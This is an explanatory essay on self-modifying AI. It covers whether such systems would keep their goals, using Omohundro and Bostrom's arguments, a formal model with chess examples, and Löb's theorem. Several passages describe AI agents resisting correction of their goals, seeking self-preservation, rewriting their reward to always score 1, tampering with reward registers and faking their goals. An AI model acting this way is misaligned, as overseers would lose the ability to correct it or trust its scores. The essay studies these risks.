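# Predicting the Motivations of Self-Modifying AI, and Whether AI Would Have Emotions Without Evolution

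## What it means for a system to modify itself and have motivations

A self-modifying AI system is one that can change its own code, learned parameters, instructions or goals, or build the system that replaces it. Researchers have long disagreed about whether anyone could predict what such a system would end up pursuing. Some argue that if it can rewrite everything about itself, it can presumably rewrite its goals, so its eventual goals seem unpredictable. Others reply that a system with a goal has good reason to keep that goal while it changes everything else, which would make the goal easier to predict than most other things about the system.

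A related dispute is whether AI would have emotions. Animals acquired fear, anger, attachment and the wish to stay alive through natural selection, and no AI system has that ancestry. Some people infer that AI would have none of these. Others expect something similar to arise from training, competition among AI systems, or the human writing that models learn from. Both disputes are about where a mind's motives come from and what keeps them in place. For an animal, genes largely explain both. Selection gave the mouse its fear of open ground, for example, and the mouse cannot remove it. A self-modifying machine has no such evolutionary history and could change its own motives.

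### Four forms of self-modification

A present-day AI system such as Anthropic's Claude has two main parts. One is the model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The other is an ordinary computer program that passes text to the model, lets it use tools, stores its notes and controls when it runs again.

The mildest kind of self-modification is a change to that surrounding program. A coding agent (a model that does tasks on a computer with little supervision) might find that its file-search tool keeps missing results, and rewrite the tool. This doesn't change the weights, but it may change the agent's behaviour a good deal.

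An agent can also edit its written principles. Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session and have permission to add to it, so an agent that writes "do not ask before deleting old files" has changed how it will act in later sessions. AI companies write much longer statements of how a model should behave and use them in training. A model that revised one of these statements would change how future models are trained to behave.

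Retraining is a deeper form of self-modification because it changes the model's weights. A model might, for example, write practice problems, mark its own attempts and start a training run on the ones it marked correct. Nobody can tell how this has affected the system's aims just by inspecting the new weights.

Finally, a system can build a successor by helping to design, train and test a new model that shares no weights with it and perhaps little code. "Modifying itself" describes this only loosely. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) asked what "self" refers to if most of the source code changes between generations, and suggested describing such a system as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. That description assumes the goals stay the same, which is the point in dispute. Even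 if we count a successor as the same system only when it has the same goals, its goals may still differ.

Most self-modification does not make a system much more capable. Some computer viruses scramble their own code to escape detection, but this gives them no new abilities. Other programs can improve themselves, but only up to a point. Yampolskiy's example is a program that makes other programs faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more passes it gets no faster. Recursive self-improvement continues because each improved version is also better at making the next improvement.

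The British mathematician I. J. Good considered that possibility in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher David Chalmers later recast the argument as an induction. If AI₀ can build a slightly more capable AI₁, and every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI, then some later AIₙ will be superintelligent. The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption of proportionate gains, and the self-optimizing program is a small case where that assumption fails.

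Good's argument is about ability, but it includes a condition about motives. The ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote about self-improving machines at about the same time. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he expected that as a machine improved both itself and its model of itself, the phenomena people associate with "consciousness" and "intuition" would begin to appear.

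### How much of AI development AI systems now do

In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively, but the leading AI companies in 2026 publish figures on how much of the work of building their next model is done by the current one.

Coding agents routinely change the programs that surround a model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Presumably that includes tools Claude runs in. Models also write and run the code that trains other models. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to get the same result faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A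 skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

Agents have also run a research project from hypothesis to result. Anthropic asked a group of them to study whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

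That division of labour is typical. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported for Reuters that by the company's own measure Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from around 1% early in the year. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were active at a time on the main internal platform. Anthropic screens each action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month, or more than 21,000.

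The situation at OpenAI is similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People there still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The agents' abilities are also uneven. According to OpenAI figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they complete 46% of multi-hour research jobs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

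Companies have reasons to slant accounts of their own progress, so outside assessments are more credible. The best so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, and its best guess was that AI itself had caused the speedup. The range around the estimate is wide, roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The estimate may also hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic,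 which had the right to remove confidential material, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers largely have to trust METR's judgment that AI caused the speedup.

A doubling of the overall pace implies a much larger effect on the researchers' work. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of that effect in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the pace requires efficiency gains to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding those gains takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold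 rise requires four to nine times the labour. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra settles on roughly ten times the labour, with a great deal of uncertainty.

Whether this already counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which is already happening. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says no system has done this yet. Chan and Huamani quote METR's judgement that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, along with reports from Anthropic's researchers that this could change soon. People still choose the objectives, which is the important fact for motives. But other models now do a growing share of the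 work that turns an objective into a trained model, and a successor's aims could shift at any step.

### Goals, utility and discounting

Such a system has motives if it pursues some outcomes over others, whether or not it feels anything. A final goal is one it pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with another goal.

A program that manages a greenhouse might have growing tomatoes as its only final goal. Repairing the heater would then be an instrumental goal, which the program drops once the heater works. Its final goal stays the same, but people who watch a system abandon one aim for another can easily mistake this for a change in its final goal.

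A utility function represents the program's preferences exactly by giving each outcome a number, here the kilograms of tomatoes harvested. The program can harvest 100 kg this season, or spend the season repairing the greenhouse and harvest 120 kg in the next. Based on utility alone, it would choose the repairs. But many agents also discount the future by multiplying an outcome's value by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9 per season, the later harvest is worth 0.9 × 120 = 108, so the program makes the repairs. With a factor of 0.8, it is worth 96, so the program harvests now. If the repairs might fail, the program also multiplies by their chance of success.

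Two systems with the same final goal can behave quite differently if their discount factors differ, and the gap becomes much larger over long periods. An outcome 20 steps away keeps about 82% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99, about 12% at 0.9 and about 1% at 0.8. Predicting what a system will do in the long run therefore requires knowing both its goal and its discount factor, and a self-modifying system might change either. A utility function is a way of describing consistent preferences, and a language model is unlikely to have one written down inside it. How well a utility function describes any actual model is an empirical question.

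### Predicting actions and predicting goals

A club player facing a strong chess program can't predict its next move, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. But the player can predict with near certainty that the program will win, because they know it is trying to win and is good at chess. If the program rewrites its own search routines and becomes stronger, the player will find its moves even harder to predict but can be more confident that it will win, as long as the rewrite doesn't change its definition of winning.

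The example shows that people can sometimes predict what a system wants even when they cannot predict what it will do. It does not show that anyone knows what a given AI system wants. Programmers wrote the chess program's aim into it, whereas a language model gets its aims from training. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise a score, but the trained model may pursue something else. Observers then have to infer its goal from its behaviour, and the same behaviour usually fits several goals. An AI greenhouse manager that tends its tomatoes well might want healthy tomatoes, its owner's approval, or to be left running.

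Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing in the 2000s did much to turn Good's speculation into a worry about goals, warned against assuming that other minds would have human motives. His example was old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, as though any alien would find her attractive. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) repeats the example and adds that an evolved alien might at least be expected to care about food, injury and its young, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, including counting grains of sand.

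Bostrom thinks prediction is still possible, and offers three routes to it. One is design competence. If the designers can build a system that stably pursues the goal they choose, then an observer who knows that goal can predict what the system will want. Stability is a demanding requirement for a system that can modify itself. Another route is inheritance. A digital mind copied in detail from a human brain might keep that person's motives even after becoming far more intelligent, though Bostrom warns that the copying or the later enhancement could corrupt them. Language models partly resemble this case because they learn from the writing of millions of people, though they aren't copies of any particular person.

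The remaining route, convergent instrumental reasons, requires no knowledge of the final goal. Some things are useful for almost any purpose, so almost any capable agent has reason to seek them. Staying in operation is one example, because an agent that still exists next year can usually do more for a goal that lies in the future. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008 about what he called "basic AI drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner pull like hunger or fear. Most people have sound instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. A machine could likewise resist being switched off without anything resembling fear.

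This kind of prediction improves as systems become more intelligent, because a more capable agent is more likely to recognize what would serve its goals. However, it mostly lets us predict the means an agent would use, not its final goals. We could predict that a system will seek computing power without knowing what it would use the power for. The exception is that an agent has an instrumental reason to protect its present final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later.

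## Why a goal-directed agent would keep its goals when it rewrites itself

An agent has an instrumental reason to protect its final goals only if it judges each rewrite by the goals it has now. Researchers disagree about how often an agent that judges this way would accept a change to its goals, and about whether an agent must judge its rewrites this way.

### Omohundro's argument

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that has some goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. The goal can be anything, and the system can be a neural network, a theorem prover or something else.

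When a goal-directed system changes its own software or hardware, the effects last for the rest of its existence. A chess robot that makes its search faster will play better in every later game. If the rewrite also shifts its goal slightly, it may behave badly in every later game by its present standards. For this reason, Omohundro expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing their own code.

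A self-modifying agent would also want to know exactly what its goals are. Programmers may leave a goal implicit in an algorithm, which does no harm if the system never changes. But a system that expects its later versions to rewrite themselves too has to state its goals clearly for them. Otherwise one of them could lose a goal while cleaning up the algorithm that contained it.

Omohundro thought the agent would state its goals clearly as a utility function. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere it likes better. A theorem from economics shows that an agent with no such weaknesses behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Competitors in a market or an ecosystem exploit only the weaknesses they have found. A system that can inspect its own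 design could look for all of them in advance and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix.

After writing down its utility function, the system would protect it from change. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist talks it into wanting to burn them. The agent would then work against its original goal, which is worse than only failing to achieve it.

The step about utility functions is the weakest, and the argument doesn't need it. Bostrom points out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses money only to someone who knows how to exploit them. If it doesn't expect to meet such a person, or never bets, it has little reason to put effort into becoming consistent. The same seems true of inconsistent preferences. Even without a utility function, the book lover would have reason to reject a book-burning successor if it could foresee what the successor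 would do and cared about what happens to books after the rewrite.

Omohundro also doubted that engineers could avoid the issue by preventing self-modification. If changing its code would serve its goal, a capable system would look for a way around any barrier. Even if it were designed to feel revulsion at altering itself, it might build a separate agent to run the improved code.

### Bostrom's version and its exceptions

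Bostrom calls the same tendency "goal-content integrity" and restricts it to final goals. He considers it more basic, in a sense, than self-preservation. A program that can copy itself and move between computers loses little when one copy shuts down if another copy keeps pursuing the same goal. This seems strange to people because survival is usually one of their final goals. Bostrom suggests that if programs freely swapped memories and skills, their final goals might be a better way to tell them apart than their bodies or pasts.

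There is some support for the idea that this holds across many different goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were picked at random, and found a bias towards choices that preserve those desires, as Bostrom had conjectured. But this is only a tendency, and an agent with several final goals may not keep every one of them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar argument about self-preservation, that staying in operation may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set. An AI greenhouse manager that wants both a large harvest and low water use has reason to protect the combination, with the weight it now gives to each, but it might still give up one of the two if the other gained enough. So someone who knows only one of an agent's final goals cannot safely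 infer that that goal will last.

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may change its final goals on purpose.

One exception is social signalling, where others can see what an agent wants and use this to predict how it will act. Suppose the greenhouse manager needs heating fuel in winter but can pay only in spring. If it cares only about tomatoes, it has no reason to pay once the fuel has arrived, so a supplier who can read its code will refuse the deal. The manager could then adopt keeping its agreements as a new final goal and let the supplier check its code. This helps it grow tomatoes, because it brings in the fuel. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a harsher version, in which an agent gives itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating harms the agent too, and makes the desire known as a deterrent.

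*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that the gains from cooperation and bargaining could give an advanced AI a general motive to alter its goals. In its example, an AI that originally wants paperclips makes itself hate giving in to blackmail, in a way that convinces potential blackmailers. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to, because the changes to its goals were real. Its best option at the start would have been to keep the original goal and fool people about it, so a sincere change makes sense only if others could detect a fake one. But once the AI has changed, the argument for goal preservation applies to its new goals, so a goal adopted as a tactic can outlast the situation that made it useful.

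Social preferences are a separate reason for an agent to change its goals, which applies when other people care about those goals for their own sake. Suppose the manager harvests 100 kg of tomatoes a season from one greenhouse, and the owner will hand over a second greenhouse to any manager that sincerely cares about saving water. A manager with that extra concern might harvest only 80 kg from each greenhouse, but its total would be 160 kg. So to grow more tomatoes, the manager should become somewhat less devoted to them. Bostrom adds that an agent might also change its goals to frustrate someone else's wishes.

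An agent may also have preferences about its own goals. In Bostrom's example, one of an agent's final goals is to become an agent motivated by compassion, which it would achieve by rewriting its other goals. Omohundro gives a more artificial example, a utility function that measures how long the utility function stored inside the agent has the value zero. The agent would maximize it by overwriting the stored function with one that is always zero, though Omohundro doubts that anyone would want to build such a system.

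The last reason is that a utility function takes up memory. A complete one might rank every crop in every kind of soil, using memory that the manager could use for planning. If the manager will almost certainly never grow rice, deleting the part about rice may be worth the risk.

People change their goals deliberately too. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to come to value that child for its own sake, even if they don't yet do so or even like children much. Bostrom suggests that they may want to become someone who values a child that way, or may want the experience of parenthood, which brings the change of goals with it. He also thinks people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are.

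In all four of Bostrom's situations, the agent still judges the change by the goals it already has. The basic reasoning therefore still holds, but the exceptions make it less useful for forecasting. To predict whether an agent's goals will stay the same, an observer would have to know who can inspect the agent, what those people want from it and how much its memory costs.

### A mathematical model of self-modification

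Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, described arguments like Omohundro's as "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical". Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, built a mathematical model and proved when an agent in it would keep its goals and when it would not.

At each step of the model, the agent takes an action and then observes something. The history, h, is the record of all its actions and observations so far. A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The utility function, u, scores each step from 0 to 1, and the agent adds up the scores of all future steps, discounted by a factor γ per step. The total is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

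The agent modifies itself through its actions. Each action combines something the agent does in the world, such as a chess move, with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The agent can stay the same by choosing the one it already has. Changing the utility function also changes the policy, because the later self will act on its new goals. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because an agent that plays better as it gains experience can be following a single policy that takes experience into account.

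Given its history h, the agent picks the action a with the highest expected value, Q(h, a). Whether it keeps its goals depends on how it calculates that value. In the formulas below, E is the average over what the agent might observe next, h′ is the history after the action and the observation, and V is the value of everything after that. The agent's utility function at step t is uₜ, and its policy is πₜ.

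A hedonistic agent judges each future step by whatever utility function it will have by then:

Q(h, a) = E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′)]

An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, and assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions no matter what it does to itself:

Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γVₜ(h′, πₜ)]

A realistic agent also judges the future by its current utility function, but it takes into account that the new policy will be the one choosing:

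Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γVₜ(h′, πₜ₊₁)]

### The chess player that could score itself

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. At each step it receives a reward between 0 and 1, depending on whether its move was legal and whether somebody has just won. Its utility function is that reward. The designer wants it to look for good moves, but the agent finds a bug in the interface that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

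Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent that keeps playing scores an average of 0.6 per step. An agent that gives itself a score of 1 whatever happens has no reason to play well, so by the old measure it would score perhaps 0.1 per step. A steady score is worth ten times its amount per step, counting from the step after the choice.

| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to act | Value of switching | Value of playing on | Choice |
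|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Current or future | 10 | 6 | Switches |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 1 | 6 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent predicts a future of perfect scores after the switch. The realistic agent predicts the same future but scores it by the chess reward, and so finds it almost worthless. The ignorant agent expects to play just as well after the switch, so it predicts no gain or loss.

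Each of these results holds well beyond chess. Theorem 14 covers hedonistic agents. Let π′ be the policy of always choosing the utility function that returns 1. Then for every policy π and every history h,

V(h, π) ≤ V(h, π′) = 1/(1 − γ).

No policy can score higher than declaring every outcome perfect. It is harder to predict what the agent would do afterwards. It might not care whether anyone switches it off. In the worst case, it would care only about staying in operation to keep receiving perfect scores. Everitt and colleagues compare such an agent to a computer virus, but far more intelligent.

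Theorem 15 covers ignorant agents. If two policies π and π̃ are identical except that π̃ makes a different self-modification at some step, then

V(h, π) = V(h, π̃).

The ignorant agent has no motive to change itself or to avoid changing itself, so the danger is that it will do so by accident. A Mars rover that leaves its own computer out of its model of the world might damage that computer by driving into a rock.

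Theorem 16 is the formal counterpart of Omohundro's argument. Let Q₁ be the realistic value measured by the agent's original utility function, and let the original policy π₁ be optimal by that measure. Then at every step t, after any history h that the agent actually reaches,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

The agent's current policy performs exactly as well, measured by the original goal, as the policy it started with, no matter how many times the agent has rewritten itself.

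The proof assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy. Suppose it is still acting optimally at step t and considers adopting a policy that would make a suboptimal choice after some possible observation. It could instead take the same action in the world and choose π₁ for the next step, which would do at least as well after every other observation and strictly better after this one. The agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, so the flawed policy has a strictly lower expected value than π₁, and an agent that is choosing optimally will reject it. Any policy it adopts must therefore be optimal, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

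A realistic agent is more or less defined as one that maximizes its original utility while allowing for the effects of its own rewrites, and Everitt and colleagues concede that its good performance is "nearly tautological". Theorem 16 still improves on a 2012 result by Bill Hibbard, who proved that an agent of this type has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. His proof left open whether the agent might also have harmful optimal policies, which Theorem 16 rules out.

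Together, the three results also show that maximizing expected value is not enough to preserve a goal. Hedonistic and ignorant agents also maximize expected value, each by its own formula. To keep its goal safe, an agent has to anticipate what its rewrites will do and judge the outcome by its current goals.

The agent also has to care about the future. If it would play the same chess move now whether or not it switches goals, refusing to switch is better by γ × (0.6 − 0.1)/(1 − γ). That comes to 4.5 with a discount factor of 0.9, but only 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. An agent with a discount factor of 0 would care only about the current move and have no reason to keep its goal.

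### What the theorem assumes and what it costs

Theorem 16 describes an agent that always chooses perfectly and knows exactly what each rewrite will do. Real systems make mistakes, and a system may be unable to prove that its successor will share its goals even when it wants to. On the other hand, Everitt and colleagues let their agent change itself in any way at any time, and it keeps its goal despite having more freedom to change it than a real system would.

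The theorem also assumes that rewrites have no effects except through the agent's later behaviour, so the environment doesn't respond to them and the utility function doesn't score them. This excludes all of Bostrom's exceptions. Signalling and social preferences matter only where other people react to an agent's goals. Storage matters only where a smaller utility function frees resources the agent can use, and preferences about its own goals require a utility function that scores goals. The theorem is therefore stronger for an agent working alone than for one that others can inspect and bargain with.

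Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the agent will keep acting as its original goal recommends in the situations it actually encounters. The agent could still rewrite parts of its utility function that don't affect those actions. A chess player could delete its evaluation of an opening it will never play. More worryingly, it could lose a prohibition that doesn't affect any choice it expects to face. People who relied on the prohibition as a safeguard would see no change in its behaviour unless something happened that the model leaves out.

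A stable goal also does not guarantee that the agent will play chess honestly. The agent's utility function is the reward it receives, and it can raise that reward by tampering with the program that sends it. Theorem 16 does not rule this out, because the tampering leaves the utility function unchanged. Omohundro describes the same problem. A robot whose utility function is the number in its register of games won can increase that number directly. It would gain nothing from a false entry if its utility function referred to games actually won in the world.

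The most serious problem is that a realistic agent protects a wrong goal just as firmly as a right one. For example, the designers of the chess agent might discover that they rewarded it for winning when they wanted it to give beginners a close game. The corrected agent would win less often and might score 0.3 a step by the original measure, for a total of 3. Staying as it is would score 6, so the agent has a reason to prevent the correction, even though it may understand what the designers meant. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because in the model only the agent can change its utility function, but the calculation is the same whoever makes the change.

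Having the agent learn its goal from people over time does not necessarily solve this problem. If the learning works by replacing the utility function, a realistic agent will prefer to stop learning, since every later replacement is a loss by the standard of its current utility function. Giving the agent a fixed goal of doing what people turn out to want would be safer, because only its beliefs about their wishes would change. Exploration, which means trying options that look inferior in case they turn out better than expected, raises a similar problem. If exploring lowers its expected score, a realistic agent may remove the part of itself that explores.

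### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object to the claim that a rational agent will preserve its goals because doing so helps to achieve them. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. Means-rationality is close to the standard notion of instrumental rationality, on which someone is instrumentally rational insofar as she "adopts suitable means to her ends" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Instrumental Rationality*, 2013). Bostrom's argument can rely only on this notion, because it is supposed to cover agents with any final goal.

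In an example adapted from the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Overnight she will lose this goal unless she presses a button to preserve it. She paints all through the first day, doesn't press the button, wakes up with no interest in the wall and leaves it half finished. She worked towards the goal while she had it and stopped only after losing it. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

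The obvious reply is that she makes her mistake on the first evening, when she decides not to press the button while still wanting the wall to be blue and knowing it won't be unless she presses it. If she had thrown away the paint that evening, everyone would call that irrational, even though the wall wasn't due to be finished until the next day.

Southan and colleagues accept the verdict about the paint but deny that it applies to giving up the goal. In their view, means-rationality forbids people to set themselves up for failure at their own goals. Someone who throws away the paint does this, because she will still have the goal the next day, but someone who gives up the goal will no longer want the wall finished, so leaving it unfinished won't be a failure for her.

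The timing argument works only if Marian's goal is something like never failing at a goal she has at the time. She could then drop the goal of a blue wall without failing. But if she wants the wall to be blue, an unpainted wall is a reason not to drop that goal, even if she won't mind by then. Most goals that people worry about in AI are of this kind. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible would judge a future by its number of paperclips, even if it would no longer want them in that future.

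This reply gives Marian a strong reason to press the button, but Southan and colleagues can answer that it assumes too much about what having a goal involves. They understand a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and an agent might intend something without caring deeply about it. If we judge that a man who would cheerfully take a pill that made him want to murder people doesn't really object to murder, our judgement may rest on his belief that murder is wrong, or on the misery that murdering would bring him. An arbitrary AI system may lack such reasons. The example of a wall is a fairer test because it doesn't bring in these reasons, and intuitions about it are less firm.

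Southan and colleagues conclude that an agent that abandoned its goals would not be making an instrumental mistake. They do not deny that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they do not predict that intelligent systems will abandon their goals.

Forecasting an agent's behavior depends on how it makes choices, whether or not philosophers would call those choices rational. The realistic chess player refuses to switch because it compares 1 with 6, and it doesn't need to be persuaded that reason requires it to refuse. An agent built to disregard failures at goals it no longer has would choose differently, because it would see no loss in giving up chess. The ignorant agent sees no loss either, but this agent would know exactly what was going to happen.

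Theorem 16 holds despite the timing problem, but the problem undermines an inference that people often draw from Omohundro and Bostrom, that greater intelligence by itself will make an agent protect its goals. An agent can be very good at finding means to its ends and still be hedonistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense. More intelligence would only help it find the command that sets its score to 1. Predicting that a particular system will preserve its goals requires evidence that it evaluates its future by its present goals.

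Developers have a practical motive to build systems that care about keeping their goals, at least for the length of a job. Nobody could rely on an agent for a two-day task if, on the first evening, it didn't care whether it would lose interest by morning. But success at long tasks is evidence only that an agent cares about finishing its present task. It may still not care what its successor will want next year.

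## Whether a system can prove that its successor shares its goals

An agent that cares about its successor's goals has to check them before it switches over. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent doesn't need to check, because it knows exactly what every rewrite will do. A real system would have to check very reliably, because an error in one rewrite carries over to every later version. If each rewrite independently has a 99.9% chance of leaving the goal intact, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. This is why much of the early work on the problem focused on mathematical proof.

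### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only once it has proved that the rewrite will pay off. The program starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher reasons from axioms, meaning statements that it takes as given. They describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine then repeats three steps:

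1. The proof searcher writes a candidate program that would change some or all of the machine's code, and derives theorems about what would happen if it ran.
2. It checks whether it has proved that running the candidate at some time t has a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone: u(switch at t) > u(don't switch at t).
3. If it has, and t is still in the future, the machine runs the candidate. Otherwise the search goes on.

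If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for other rewrites, so it makes a small improvement only if it can prove that doing so is better than waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in this sense, provided that its axioms are consistent.

A rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms that define the utility function. But the machine evaluates each rewrite by its current utility function, as the realistic agent does, so it would change its goal only if it could prove that the change served the goal it already had. Because it requires proof, the machine has to ignore every improvement that it cannot prove useful.

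### Approving a successor without predicting it

An agent can't predict everything that a smarter successor will do, just as a club player can't predict a strong chess program's moves. If it could, it would hardly need the successor. So the agent has to approve the successor based on general facts about how it chooses, without knowing what it will choose. This is called Vinge's principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that authors can't say exactly what a character much smarter than themselves would do.

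One natural way to satisfy the principle is to build a successor that acts only on proof. For example, an AI greenhouse manager might take an action only when it has proved that the action is safe for the tomatoes. It plans to build a faster version of itself that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. It doesn't know what the faster version will do, but it knows that the faster version will prove each action safe before taking it. If the manager can trust those proofs, it can approve the successor.

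### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a formal system cannot vouch for its own proofs in this way. Let T be a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write T ⊢ P for "T proves P", and let □P be the statement, inside T, that T proves P. Löb's theorem is:

If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

In words, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T can already prove P itself.

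The proof uses Gödel's methods to write a self-referential sentence S that amounts to "if T proves S, then P". Suppose that T proves □P → P. Inside T, we can reason as follows. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, and together these give a proof of P. P then follows from □P → P. So if T proves S, then P. This is what S says, so we have proved S. T can therefore prove that S has a proof, and P follows.

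Let Safe(b) mean that action b is safe for the tomatoes. The greenhouse manager can prove that if its successor does b, then □Safe(b), because the successor acts only on proofs. To approve the successor, the manager needs to prove that if the successor does b, then Safe(b). The missing step is □Safe(b) → Safe(b). By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it can already prove safe. The manager would have to find those proofs itself, one action at a time, which Vinge's principle rules out. If T proved the missing step for every action, it would also prove every action safe, including harmful ones such as spraying the tomatoes with weedkiller.

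A simple repair is to give the manager stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₁ contain everything in T₀, plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. A manager that reasons in T₁ can then trust a successor that reasons in T₀. But that successor can't trust another system that uses T₀, so its own successor needs even weaker axioms. A manager that starts a hundred levels up, with T₁₀₀, can have a hundred generations of successors. Each may be faster than the one before but can prove less, and the last can't approve a successor in this way.

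The Gödel machine seems to have the same problem. Schmidhuber thinks it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the time the change takes. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if the rewrites they justify are good. To prove that in general, the machine would have to show that its own future proofs are correct.

### Tiling agents and logical induction

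Löb's theorem rules out the obvious design for a self-trusting agent, but not every design. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for agents that could approve an endless series of successors much like themselves, goals included. They called such agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found two constructions in which each agent in an infinite sequence can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's axioms are weaker than a minimum set at the start. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver added another construction, which replaces truth with a weaker notion of what a reasoner may assert.

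An agent can also trust its successor too easily. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a "procrastination paradox" for agents that trust their future selves without good reason. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. On Monday it trusts that its later self will press the button, so it does something else. If it reasons the same way every day, it never presses the button, even though it never runs into a contradiction.

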